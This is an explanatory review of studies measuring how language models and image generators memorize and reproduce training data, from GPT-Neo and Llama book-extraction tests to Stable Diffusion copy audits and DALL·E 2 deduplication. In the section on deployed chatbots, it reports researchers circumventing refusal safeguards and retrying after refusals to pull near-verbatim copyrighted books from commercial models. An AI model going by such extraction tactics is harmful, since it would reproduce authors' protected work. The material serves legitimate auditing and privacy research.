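The GPT-2 study had also found signs that larger models memorize more and that repeated text is more likely to be memorized, but its evidence on model size came from fewer than 30 web addresses. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured both effects, and that of prompt length, on a much larger scale by using training text as prompts. They tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion weights, on the Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection that the models were trained on. Testing all of it on the largest model would have kept one graphics processor busy for more than 30 years, so they drew two samples:

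- 50,000 sequences chosen at random;
- about 500,000 sequences chosen by length and repetition, with 1,000 from each narrow range, such as those that occur 724 to 861 times.

The model received everything except the last 50 tokens of a sequence and had to reproduce those exactly by greedy decoding. On the second sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. The rate also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, and models only rarely reproduced sequences that occurred just a few times. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450.

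These percentages are high because the second sample overrepresents repeated text by design. They are useful for comparing models or prompts, but they don't measure how much of the Pile a model memorized. Carlini and colleagues report that the largest model memorized at least 1% of it.

Larger GPT-Neo models might complete more sequences from their training data just because they guess better. "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" tested this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its rate hardly grew with model size. Most of the sequences it completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. Better guessing therefore can't explain much of the difference between small and large GPT-Neo models. Guessing may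 account for even less than 6%, since GPT-2's training data also came from the web and could have included some of the same passages.

The result for prompt length is less clear because the team tested different sequences at each length. A 500-token sequence that occurs hundreds of times is probably a different kind of text from a 100-token one. It is more likely to be a complete license, for example. A later study of books used a fairer test, varying the prompt while keeping the passage the same.

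### Whole books in open-weight models

A rate for an entire training set doesn't tell a novelist anything about her novel. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* measures memorization one book at a time, with a window that slides through the text:

1. Take the first 100 tokens of the book. The first half is the prefix and the second half is the suffix.
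2. Compute the probability that the model produces the suffix exactly, if it draws each token from its 40 most likely choices.
3. Move the window forward by ten characters and repeat until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 overlapping windows.
4. Mark every character that lies in at least one suffix with a probability of 0.1% or more. The marked share of the book is its coverage.

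The windows overlap because nobody outside the developer knows where the training text was cut into pieces, and a slightly different starting point can change the probability greatly. The overlap makes coverage a generous measure, because each character lies in roughly 15 to 20 suffixes and counts as covered if the model is likely enough to produce any one of them.

High coverage also doesn't mean that a user could get the whole book from the model. Every prefix is real text from the book, so anyone assembling a copy this way would already need half of it. Llama 3.1 70B did write a near-exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a few opening words, but that is an extreme case.

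The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, the collection of pirated e-books. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. The table shows coverage for two of the books at thresholds stricter than 0.1%.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
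| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models had both books in their training data, so training on a book doesn't determine how much of it a model memorizes. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* is about 96.3%, but its coverage of most of the 200 books is below 2%. The test extracted little besides the copyright notice from some of them, such as the play *M. Butterfly*.

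Models of similar size also differ on the same book. *The Alchemist*, which was in the random half of the sample, has 49.1% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of the last two haven't said whether they used Books3, so part of this gap may come from the training data. Use of Books3 can't explain the differences among Meta's models, which were all trained on it. At similar sizes, Llama 3 generally memorized more than Llama 2, and Llama 2 more than Llama 1.

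Larger models memorize more on average, but this doesn't hold for every book. At the 50% threshold, Pythia 12B's coverage of *Sandman Slim* is about twice that of Llama 3.1 70B, a model almost six times as large. But both figures are tiny and could come from a copyright notice or a familiar quotation.

Repetition probably explains much of the variation between books. Llama 3.1 70B memorized essentially all of the novel *1984*, but not the editor's foreword or the appendix in the same Books3 file. Copies of the novel and quotations from it are all over the web, while the foreword presumably appears in few other places.

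A model can memorize famous passages that appear in a book without training on the book. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, should have been unable to reproduce text from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It did so only in four small areas that contained widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech at the 2004 Democratic convention. A few extractable passages are therefore weak evidence that a model trained on the book.

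The study also gives a better estimate of the effect of prompt length, because it tested longer prefixes on the same books. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. But for a 2025 novel that Llama could not have trained on, longer prefixes extracted only the copyright notice and popular quotations.

### The same model with control books

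The 0.1% threshold was deliberately cautious. Outside the copyright notice and quotations, the most probable suffix in that 2025 novel had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. A passage could therefore fall far below 0.1% and still be much more probable than anything in a book the model was not trained on.

In 2026 tests with control books, Cooper and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier study, paired each of four Books3 titles with a newer book by the same author. In two of the pairs, both books belong to the same series. The controls set thresholds between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

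| Book | Coverage above the control | Coverage at 100,000 times that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had only one window above its threshold, which is effectively no evidence of memorization. This result also helps check the method, because if ordinary prose could easily pass the thresholds, many windows of *Killer Instinct* should have passed too.

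Most of the coverage of the other three books remains at a threshold 100,000 times as high, so it doesn't depend on passages that barely exceed the control. The percentages still have no error rate. The threshold comes from one control book per title, and another book by the same author might have set it higher or lower. The team also removed older quotations from the controls but not from the tested books, so the Bible verses in Coates's book count toward its 31.3% even if Llama learned them elsewhere. If Phi 4's four small areas are a good guide, such quotations could account for only a small part of the total.

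The 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code* is far above the 12.3% that Llama is likely to reproduce word for word within 100,000 attempts, but both figures come from the same list of probabilities, cut off at different points. A suffix counts as memorized if its probability is above 10⁻²¹. For a 95% chance of seeing it within 100,000 attempts, the probability has to be at least

1 − 0.05^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.00003.

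Over 50 tokens, the control book's threshold of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average probability of about 38% for each correct token, and the higher cut-off of 0.00003 corresponds to about 81% (these are geometric averages, because the probabilities multiply). If the model gives every correct token a probability of 60%, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.6⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹². This is billions of times the control book's threshold, so the evidence of memorization is strong, but a 95% chance of seeing the suffix would take about 370 billion attempts. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* falls between the two cut-offs.

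Allowing up to five token edits raises the share of passages likely to appear within 100,000 attempts from 12.3% to 18.7%. Someone could extract more than either figure indicates, because both are based on random sampling from 50-token prefixes. A longer prefix or a systematic search for the most probable continuation can produce passages that sampling almost never would.

### Books from four deployed models

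Auditors of commercial chatbots can't compute these probabilities, because they see only the text of the replies. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four deployed models by giving them the opening of a book and repeatedly asking for more. The team had to circumvent safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the initial request.

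Nobody outside the companies knows for certain what these models trained on, so the team counted only matches too long to be coincidence. A program lined up the output with the book, joined matching stretches that were separated by a few words, and discarded any joined stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is

near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining stretches / words in the book.

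Two matching stretches of 60 and 55 words separated by a two-word mismatch count as 115 words, while an isolated 80-word match counts as zero. Passages the model produces out of order may not count either, so the score tends to be too low.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest stretch | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
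| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. These four books were exceptions among the 13 the researchers tried, most of which Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. All four models failed to continue even the opening of *The Duchess War*, a historical romance. They also failed, as expected, on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ends.

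A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* comes to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 scored exactly zero on the same book, but it wrote scenes with the novel's characters and plot. This audit doesn't measure such text because it isn't a near-exact copy, though an author might well object to it.

The researchers repeatedly warn against reading the table as a ranking. They chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible, and mostly reported the best single run. Changing two settings that discourage repetition considerably altered the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4.0% mainly reflects where it stopped. The researchers recovered more text from the books they tested when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals.

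The experiment shows that all four models had memorized long passages from books, and that the safeguards in use in 2025 did not reliably stop the models from reproducing them. It can't show whether the same is true of later models. Anthropic had already removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app by the end of November 2025.

### When memorization happens in training

All of these audits tested finished models. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined copies of the Pythia models saved at different stages of training. They studied passages where the final model, given 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly, and separated those that occur more than five times in the training set from the rest. They compared each group with equally frequent passages that the model doesn't reproduce.

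In the Pythia model with a billion weights, the differences appeared in the first 1% of training. The model predicted the frequent memorized passages better than the comparison passages by step 256, and the rare ones by step 1,000. By step 10,000, it ranked the correct next token first more than 80% of the time in the memorized passages. Its performance on a test of basic grammar first leveled off at about the same stage, so memorization began while the model was still learning the general patterns of English.

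Each training step adjusts the weights to improve predictions on one batch of text, which can make predictions on other text worse. The researchers simulated such steps with each passage added to the batch, and measured the effects of the passage and the other text separately. Each frequent passage moved the weights toward reproducing it, while the other text moved them away. The other text hardly affected the rare passages. This suggests that frequent passages must be repeated to avoid being overwritten, while a few rare passages stay memorized because little else in the training set interferes with them.

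If that is right, removing duplicates from a training set will reduce but not eliminate memorization, which agrees with the earlier finding that models sometimes reproduce text that occurs only a few times. But the evidence is limited, because each group had only 32 passages and the team had to approximate parts of the original training process. They also selected the memorized passages from the final model, so their results don't show how much text a model memorizes early and then loses completely.

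Repeating an audit can give different results. Eichin and colleagues took their memorized passages from a list that an earlier study had compiled for the same models, but 10% to 20% of these failed when they ran the test again. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and the team attributes this to tiny numerical differences between computers. With greedy decoding, such a difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and one wrong token is enough to fail an exact-match test. The probability of the whole passage would hardly change, which is another reason to report probabilities.

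### Models that don't write from left to right

How a model learns to predict text also affects what it memorizes, or at least what the usual tests can find. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to fill in missing passages from the text on both sides. The two performed almost equally well on eight standard tasks. Given only the preceding text, the ordinary model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing each of 3,279 passages word for word, compared with 2,230 for the fill-in model, about a third fewer. But this kind of prompt matches how the ordinary model was trained, and the fill-in model might reproduce more if it also received the text after the gap.

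Audits have also covered diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* compares a diffusion model with 1.1 billion weights to a left-to-right model of the same size, trained on the same data. The researchers trained both for one further pass on the Enron emails. They then gave each model the 100 tokens that came before each of 3,000 email addresses, and counted the addresses it had at least an even chance of producing within 10,000 attempts. They also tested LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights.

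| Model | All blanks filled at once | One blank filled per step |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, 1.1 billion weights | 0 | 16 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion weights | 9 | 179 |
| Left-to-right model, 1.1 billion weights | Not applicable | 213 |

A diffusion language model that fills all the blanks at once predicts each token without any information about the others. If it fills them one at a time, each correct token makes the next easier to predict, so the number of steps can affect how much memorized text it reproduces as much as the choice of model does. An audit of LLaDA that used only a few steps would have missed almost all of the addresses the model could reproduce.

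At equal size, the left-to-right model reproduced 213 addresses and the diffusion model 16. This suggests that diffusion models reproduce fewer addresses when prompted with the preceding text, but the researchers point out that random masking prepares a model less well for such prompts than left-to-right training does. They didn't compare how well the two models recover an address from the text on both sides of it. LLaDA's count is hard to compare with the others because its original training used about 150 times as many tokens.

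### What an average rate hides

When developers report a memorization rate for a new model, they usually give the average result of the 50-token test, as in the 2024 reports on Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 that Ahmed and colleagues cite. This is the share of sampled training passages that the model completes word for word. It does not measure how often users of the finished chatbot see copied text.

Very different models can have the same average, even when the average is accurate. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces roughly 0.6% of random passages from Books3 at the 0.1% threshold. If every book were 300 pages long, a model could reach 0.6% by memorizing nearly two pages of each of the 200,000 books, or by memorizing 1,200 books completely and nothing from the rest. Tests of individual books show that Llama is closer to the second case. A typical random sample couldn't have shown this, because if an auditor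 draws 50,000 passages from 200,000 books, nearly four out of five books contribute none.

When a training set contains duplicates, the share a model has memorized depends on whether an audit counts documents or distinct texts. Suppose a training set consists of 9,000 different articles and 1,000 copies of one software license, and the model has memorized only the license. It has memorized 10% of the documents but only about 0.01% of the distinct texts. A random sample of the training set would give a result closer to 10%, but the lower figure is a better guide to the risk for a randomly chosen author.

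An audit can overstate or miss memorization of famous books, depending on how it selects passages. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google all memorized the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain well-known quotations. If an auditor tests only passages like these, almost any large model will appear to have memorized the novel. But famous novels make up such a small share of the whole training set that a model could memorize all of them without much effect on the memorization rate in a random sample.

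Rare items have even less effect on an average. A model's ability to reproduce one person's phone number makes no measurable difference to a rate computed over billions of passages, just as GPT-2's average error did not reveal the contact details it had memorized. The owner of a rare document learns more from testing that document, with the longest prefix available and comparable documents as controls, than from any published rate.

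## What audits of image generators have found

The first two large audits of an image generator both tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their results look contradictory. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues reported close matches for about 1.9% of outputs. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues confirmed copies of only about 0.03% of the pictures they tested, even though they chose pictures the model was especially likely to have memorized.

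### Two results that can't be compared

| | Somepalli and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Captions | 9,000, drawn at random | Those of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures |
| Outputs per caption | 1 | 500 |
| Rule for a match | SSCD similarity above 0.5 | At least ten near-identical outputs, with a small pixel distance to a training picture |
| Result | About 170 outputs | 94 training pictures |

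The 1.9% figure is a share of outputs, while the 0.03% figure is a share of training pictures. Suppose a model reproduces 94 pictures every time it receives one of their captions, and copies nothing else. If each picture occurs 300 times in a training set of 160 million, a random sample of 9,000 captions will contain only one or two that trigger a copy, so the per-output rate is about 0.02%. Suppose another model has memorized a single advertising layout, which it reproduces for 2% of all captions. Its per-output rate is about 100 times higher, but it would count as copying only one picture, or none if the rule requires nearly identical pixels.

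Somepalli and colleagues used a matching rule that counts partial copies, which a pixel test would probably miss. Some of the outputs they counted reused only the background of a training picture, and one kept an object and its surroundings but changed the painting on the wall. Stable Diffusion can also reproduce Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was in its training set but outside the part the team searched.

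Nasr and colleagues checked the 1,000 outputs their filter ranked highest and found another 13 near-copies that had failed the distance rule. Of the pictures they extracted, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, and most of the rest were products, logos or posters. About 35% came with an explicit notice restricting their use. Most had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, but the team had deliberately chosen captions of duplicated images, so this doesn't show how few duplicates a picture can have and still be memorized.

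Their filter needed only the captions, not the training pictures. It ranked captions by how closely repeated outputs for the same caption resembled each other, and the first 50 pictures it identified were all copies of training pictures. An outsider who can guess captions could therefore find likely copies without the training set, but would need the original pictures to confirm them.

### A cheaper search and the discovery of templates

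Nasr and colleagues had to generate 175 million pictures. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Ryan Webster avoided most of this work by looking at the first step of noise removal. After one step, an ordinary caption gives a blur, while a memorized one can already give a sharp picture. His search had four stages:

1. Take the captions of the two million most-duplicated training pictures.
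2. Run one step for each caption and measure how much the model changes the starting noise. Keep the 30,000 captions with the largest change.
3. Run one step from four different random starts, and check whether the same edges appear in the same places each time.
4. Generate full pictures for the highest-scoring captions and compare them with the training set.

The third stage runs the model four times per caption. Generating 500 pictures in 16 steps each takes 8,000 runs, or 2,000 times as many.

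Some captions that passed these tests produced pictures unlike the training picture they were paired with. Webster searched the rest of the training set and found that many of the generated pictures copied a template. For example, a flooring company had advertised its carpets with pictures of the same room, each showing a different carpet. The model reproduced the room and varied the carpet. To confirm such a copy, Webster had to find a similar training picture and mask the part that changed.

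| Model | Copies of the caption's own picture | Copies of another training picture | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

(Webster's text says that Stable Diffusion 2 produced no exact copies, although his table lists four.)

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed near-duplicates before training. This probably explains some of the fall in exact copies, but it reduced template copies much less. Advertisements that show the same room with different carpets may not count as near-duplicates, so they stay in the training set, and the model trains on the same room many times.

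The last two rows of the table don't fairly measure memorization in DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney, because Webster tried only prompts that had scored highly on Stable Diffusion 1. He ran 500 of these on DeepFloyd IF and entered about 100 into Midjourney by hand. His tests would have missed images that only the newer models had memorized.

### What counts as a copy

Later audits needed more prompts that reliably trigger copying, but LAION, the source of Stable Diffusion's training pictures, had become unavailable. *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) introduced a way to search for such prompts without LAION. The program starts with a sentence of blanks and changes one word at a time. It gets candidates for each word from a language model and is more likely to choose those that strengthen the signal in the first step of noise removal. After checking the results by reverse image search, the team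 had 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 345 and 218 from Webster's search.

The prompts far outnumber the memorized pictures. When Majhi and Bagchi audited Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2026, they could still download the originals for 1,826 of the 3,000 prompts, and those originals were 61 different pictures.

They generated one output from each of the 1,826 prompts. Only 39 outputs (2.1%) were pixel-level copies, and they reproduced five of the 61 pictures. Most of the other outputs that resembled their originals copied only the layout. SSCD can detect many of these layout copies, and the per-image significance test based on it certified 36 of the 61 pictures. The number of copied pictures for the same model and candidate list is therefore either five or 36, depending largely on whether a copied layout counts.

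The more useful answer depends on who is asking. A photographer who spent a day arranging a scene might well object to a copy of its layout. Someone worried about a medical scan would want to know whether the generated image reproduces the patient's own details, which a high SSCD score doesn't establish.

The 25 pictures that the test did not certify had a median similarity of 0.076 to their outputs, barely above the controls' 0.057. The version of the test based on maximum similarity suggests that the model may copy some of them occasionally. But an auditor who treated all 61 pictures as equally memorized would mix those the model reproduces strongly with others it hardly reproduces.

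The choice of what to search for mattered even more on Stable Diffusion 2. Majhi and Bagchi took prompts that Webster had found and matched them to LAION captions to recover the original pictures, which gave them 197 prompts and 164 different pictures, mostly of flooring. They generated eight outputs per prompt and first tested whether each prompt reproduced its own picture. The audit certified none of the 164, and the typical similarity was 0.030, lower than for the controls.

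Of the 1,576 outputs, 1,184 (about 75%) scored above 0.5 for similarity to at least one of the 164 pictures, but only 40 scored that high against the picture whose caption was used as the prompt. The pictures fell into 56 groups of similar images, and the largest group contained 65 views of one room with different floors. When given the caption of one of those 65 pictures, the model reproduces the room they all share.

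Majhi and Bagchi then scored each output, including those from the controls, by its similarity to the closest of the 164 pictures. This audit selected 189 of the 197 prompts. The controls were captions on all sorts of subjects, while the candidates were mostly about floors, so an ordinary flooring caption might score higher than these controls even if the model had memorized nothing. That could hardly explain the whole difference, since the median score was 0.72 for the trigger prompts and the highest score for any control was 0.16. Captions for flooring pictures that the model had not memorized would have been better controls.

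When they tested the groups separately, 27 of the 56 passed, including six of the nine with at least three pictures. This result is more useful to the flooring company than the 189 prompts because it gives the number of layouts the model copies. The nine larger groups also show why an audit shouldn't report every prompt as a separate discovery, since dozens of prompts can lead to the same room.

### Removing duplicates from DALL·E 2's training set

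A developer can search its complete training set, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL·E 2. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that earlier internal models sometimes reproduced training pictures. To find out how often, the company generated pictures for 50,000 training prompts, ranked them by similarity to the prompts' own training pictures, inspected the closest matches by hand, and found a few hundred real copies.

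Almost all of these were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training set. One was a drawing of a clock at one o'clock, and the training set also contained the same clock at two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. OpenAI decided to keep only one picture from each group of near-duplicates.

The training set contained hundreds of millions of pictures, so comparing every pair would have taken too much computation. OpenAI sorted the pictures into clusters and compared only those in the same cluster, which found 85% of duplicate pairs in a trial. Using five sets of clusters with different boundaries raised the figure to 97%.

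Removing duplicates cut the training set by almost a quarter. OpenAI expected this to make the model worse, because pictures of one clock at different times, for example, might teach it to tell the time. But when people compared two models that differed only in whether the duplicates had been removed, they slightly preferred the one trained without duplicates.

OpenAI then repeated the search on a model trained without duplicates and found no copies. This time it also compared all 50,000 outputs with the entire training set, so it could have caught an output that copied the training image for a different prompt. If the search would have recognized any copy, finding none in 50,000 outputs puts the true rate below about 0.006% with 95% confidence. The model trained with duplicates had produced a few hundred copies in 50,000 outputs, or around 0.6%, which is roughly 100 times that upper limit.

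This is good evidence that removing duplicates greatly reduced copying, but not that it stopped copying, and outsiders can't check the result. At a rate of 0.006%, a service that generates a million pictures a day would still produce 60 copies. The search also used only one output for each of the 50,000 prompts, which were an ordinary sample rather than captions chosen as likely to trigger copying.

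OpenAI's definition of a duplicate may have helped as well. Counting images of a clock as duplicates even when they show different times removes most images that share a template. The stricter comparison used for Stable Diffusion 2 left in many images of different carpets in the same room. Webster suggested that looser matching might be needed to remove templates, but nobody has tested this by training two versions of Stable Diffusion 2 that differ only in their deduplication method.

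### Duplicates, small training sets and rare pictures

Image generators can copy pictures that appear only once in the training set. Somepalli and colleagues trained generators on 300 and 3,000 photographs of celebrities and compared them with one trained on the full collection of 30,000. Most outputs of the model trained on 300 were extremely similar to a training picture. The model trained on 3,000 made obvious copies much less often, and the one trained on 30,000 produced similar faces but no apparent copies.

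Researchers also tested a generator trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled pictures. They generated 1,000 images in each of 100 categories and found close resemblances to the training pictures but no exact copies. The highest similarity scores came from categories such as theater curtains and bananas, where the training pictures already look alike.

Somepalli and colleagues point out that repeating every picture 1,000 times would make no difference if the amount of training stayed the same. Duplicating a picture matters because the model then trains on it more often than on the others. With only 300 pictures, the model trains on each one very often. In the part of LAION that the team searched, randomly chosen pictures occurred about 12 times on average, while pictures that closely matched an output occurred about 34 times.

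In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) tested the effect of duplication by training a model on CIFAR-10 with 64 of its 50,000 pictures repeated between two and 800 times. The repeated pictures made up about a fifth of the training set, but about a third of the model's outputs (16,605 of 50,000) were copies of them.

The team also measured memorization without generating new pictures. They gave the model a picture as if it contained a certain amount of noise, then repeatedly fed the output back in. A memorized picture stays almost the same, while an ordinary one gradually turns into something else. The score is the highest noise level at which the picture stays almost the same. In the model trained with duplicates, the median score was about 0.14 for training pictures that occurred once and for pictures outside the training set, but above 1 for training pictures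 repeated at least eight times.

This test can find memorized pictures that a search of outputs misses. In a second experiment, the researchers added unusual pictures to 10,000 from CIFAR-10, with between one and 32 copies of each. Among 100,000 outputs, they found copies only of pictures they had added about eight or more times. Their test, set to a 5% false-positive rate, could detect colored handwritten digits that the model had trained on only once. Of the added pictures that never appeared in the outputs, it flagged 88% of the digits and 22% to 26% of pictures more like the rest of CIFAR-10.

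The difference makes sense if an unusual picture has few neighbors to interfere with it. In the team's calculations for an ideal model, doubling the distance between a picture and its nearest neighbor doubles the score, while doubling the number of copies raises it by only a few percent. The number of copies has a much larger effect on how often the picture appears in outputs.

Nasr and colleagues had found a similar gap. For their small CIFAR-10 models, a statistical test could recognize around 70% of the training pictures with a false-positive rate of 1%, although only 2.5% of them appeared in the outputs. Both tests show that searching outputs is a poor way to rule out memorization of a rare picture. They don't show that someone could extract the pictures missing from the outputs, because each test starts with the picture in question.

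### How captions trigger copies

A model is more likely to copy a duplicated picture exactly when the picture's caption is duplicated too. Webster found that pictures copied exactly had the same caption as their duplicates more often than other heavily duplicated pictures did. When a caption always comes with the same picture, the training set has no other examples of what to draw for that caption.

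Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, work out how this can lead to a copy. Most image generators make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerate the difference between them. This is called guidance, and it makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. If the model has learned a caption and its picture well enough, its prediction with the prompt is already close to that picture at the first step. Without the prompt, it has only noise to go on and predicts something close to the average of all training pictures. Guidance then gives

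guided prediction ≈ average + g × (training picture − average),

where g is the strength of the guidance, often around 7.5. The model therefore moves strongly toward one picture from the start. The partly finished picture also influences the prediction without the prompt at the next step, so both predictions can end up at the same training picture.

This explains why Webster and the MemBench team could detect memorized captions after a single step. But the proof assumes that the model makes the best possible predictions and has already learned the caption and picture very well. It doesn't explain why the model learned that pair better than millions of others.

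Kim and No (2026) point out in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that Stable Diffusion 1.4 always reads a caption as 77 tokens, filling the unused places by repeating the token that marks the end of a text. The text encoder, which turns the caption into numbers, was trained to summarize the whole caption at that token. A short caption therefore gives the image generator dozens of nearly identical summaries. All the memorized prompts that earlier studies reported were shorter than 40 tokens.

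To see which parts mattered, Kim and No blanked them out and measured the similarity between the new picture and the original output:

| Part blanked out | SSCD similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| The first end-of-text token | 0.95 |
| The words of the caption | 0.42 |
| The repeated tokens after the caption | 0.07 |

The words still influence the output because the summaries depend on them, but the generator seems to get most of its information from the repeated tokens. Replacing those tokens with exclamation marks reduced the average similarity to 0.14, with almost no loss of image quality.

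Kim and No argue that Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes so few exact copies because it fills the unused places in a prompt differently, more than because duplicates were removed from its training data. Their experiments show that Stable Diffusion 1.4 needs the repeated tokens to reproduce a picture, but they don't establish this explanation. Version 1.4 had those tokens throughout training, so removing them could block copies whatever caused the memorization. The two versions also differ in their training data and text encoder. Separating the causes would require training one version with the old tokens and another with the new ones on the same pictures. OpenAI's results for DALL·E 2 make it unlikely that duplicates play only a small part.

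### Pictures and 3D shapes

In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models memorize pictures more easily than 3D shapes. They took 50,000 digital objects, made one picture of each from a fixed angle, and trained one model on the pictures and another on the objects. Both models had nearly the same design and used the same captions.

The team measured memorization with the data-copying score, which is negative when outputs are closer to the training set than held-out items are. They tried three ways of measuring that closeness. Two used image descriptors, SSCD and DINOv2, on pictures of each shape from 12 angles. The third, light field distance, compares the outlines of two objects from ten angles, and it had agreed best with people's judgments about copied shapes.

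| Measure of similarity | Score for pictures | Score for 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | −8.71 | 2.49 |
| DINOv2 | 8.58 | 15.70 |
| Light field distance | Not applicable | −5.60 |

Pictures score lower than shapes on both image descriptors, and the picture score from SSCD is also lower than the shape score from light field distance. Pu and colleagues conclude that the model memorized pictures more than shapes. Their examples support this, since the generated pictures closely repeated training pictures while the shapes had new features, such as a toy with floating wings.

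The scores alone are weaker evidence. With DINOv2, they show no sign that the model copied pictures. A negative score can also come from outputs that are too typical, a problem that a swap test would avoid. The pictures were nearly gray and showed each object from only one side, so they contained less information than the shapes. The result may therefore apply more to simple data than to pictures in general, and it is hard to extend to photographs.

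The same study found that memorization of shapes increased as captions became more detailed, from a phrase to a sentence to a paragraph. This fits the idea that a specific caption points to fewer training items. The effect of guidance strength was less obvious. Memorization was highest at a strength of 3 and lower beyond it. For one caption, the model produced a close copy of a training lamp at a strength of 3, but only a slender cylinder at 5 and 7, apparently because it was following parts of the caption instead of the whole. An auditor who tests only one guidance setting could miss copies that appear at another.

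### How much applies to newer generators

Most of the evidence about large image generators comes from Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, because researchers could download the models and knew which images were in their training data. The main exceptions are OpenAI's search for copies in DALL·E 2's output, the test of Google's Imagen by a team that included Google researchers, and Webster's tests of prompts on DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney. Kim and No say that newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX have not been systematically examined for memorization.

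The 1.9% and the 94 pictures can't be assumed to hold for newer generators, which have different training sets and text encoders, and whose developers may have removed duplicates more thoroughly. A model that processes captions differently may not have the problem with repeated end-of-text tokens. Other changes could increase memorization. On CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues found that as output quality improved, the share of training pictures a test could identify rose from 7% to nearly all of them, at a 1% false-positive rate.

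The causes of memorization are more likely to carry over to newer models than the measured rates. Pictures that appear many times with the same caption and products photographed many times in the same setting are obvious places to start with any model. An auditor with a newer model's weights could also adapt the MemBench search, which doesn't need the training set. But a reverse image search finds only pictures that are still on the web.

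A photographer can test even a closed model by prompting it with the captions of her own pictures, preferably in their original wording, and generating several images for each. She should also look for copied layouts and backgrounds, since a search for identical pixels would have missed most of the copying in Stable Diffusion.

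## Checking a claim that data was unlearned

An inspector can check whether a company has deleted a record from a database by searching for it, but a model's weights contain no records to search. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, point out that checks on unlearning can therefore give only probabilities. They also note that developers have little reason to unlearn data thoroughly, because this tends to make the model less accurate. They name Everalbum and Clearview AI as examples of companies that kept personal data after people asked them to delete it.

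### Three different claims

A developer who says that a model has unlearned an item may mean any of these:

| Claim | What would disprove it | What an audit before and after the change can show |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer outputs the item | A copy in its output | How often copies appear with the tested prompts and settings |
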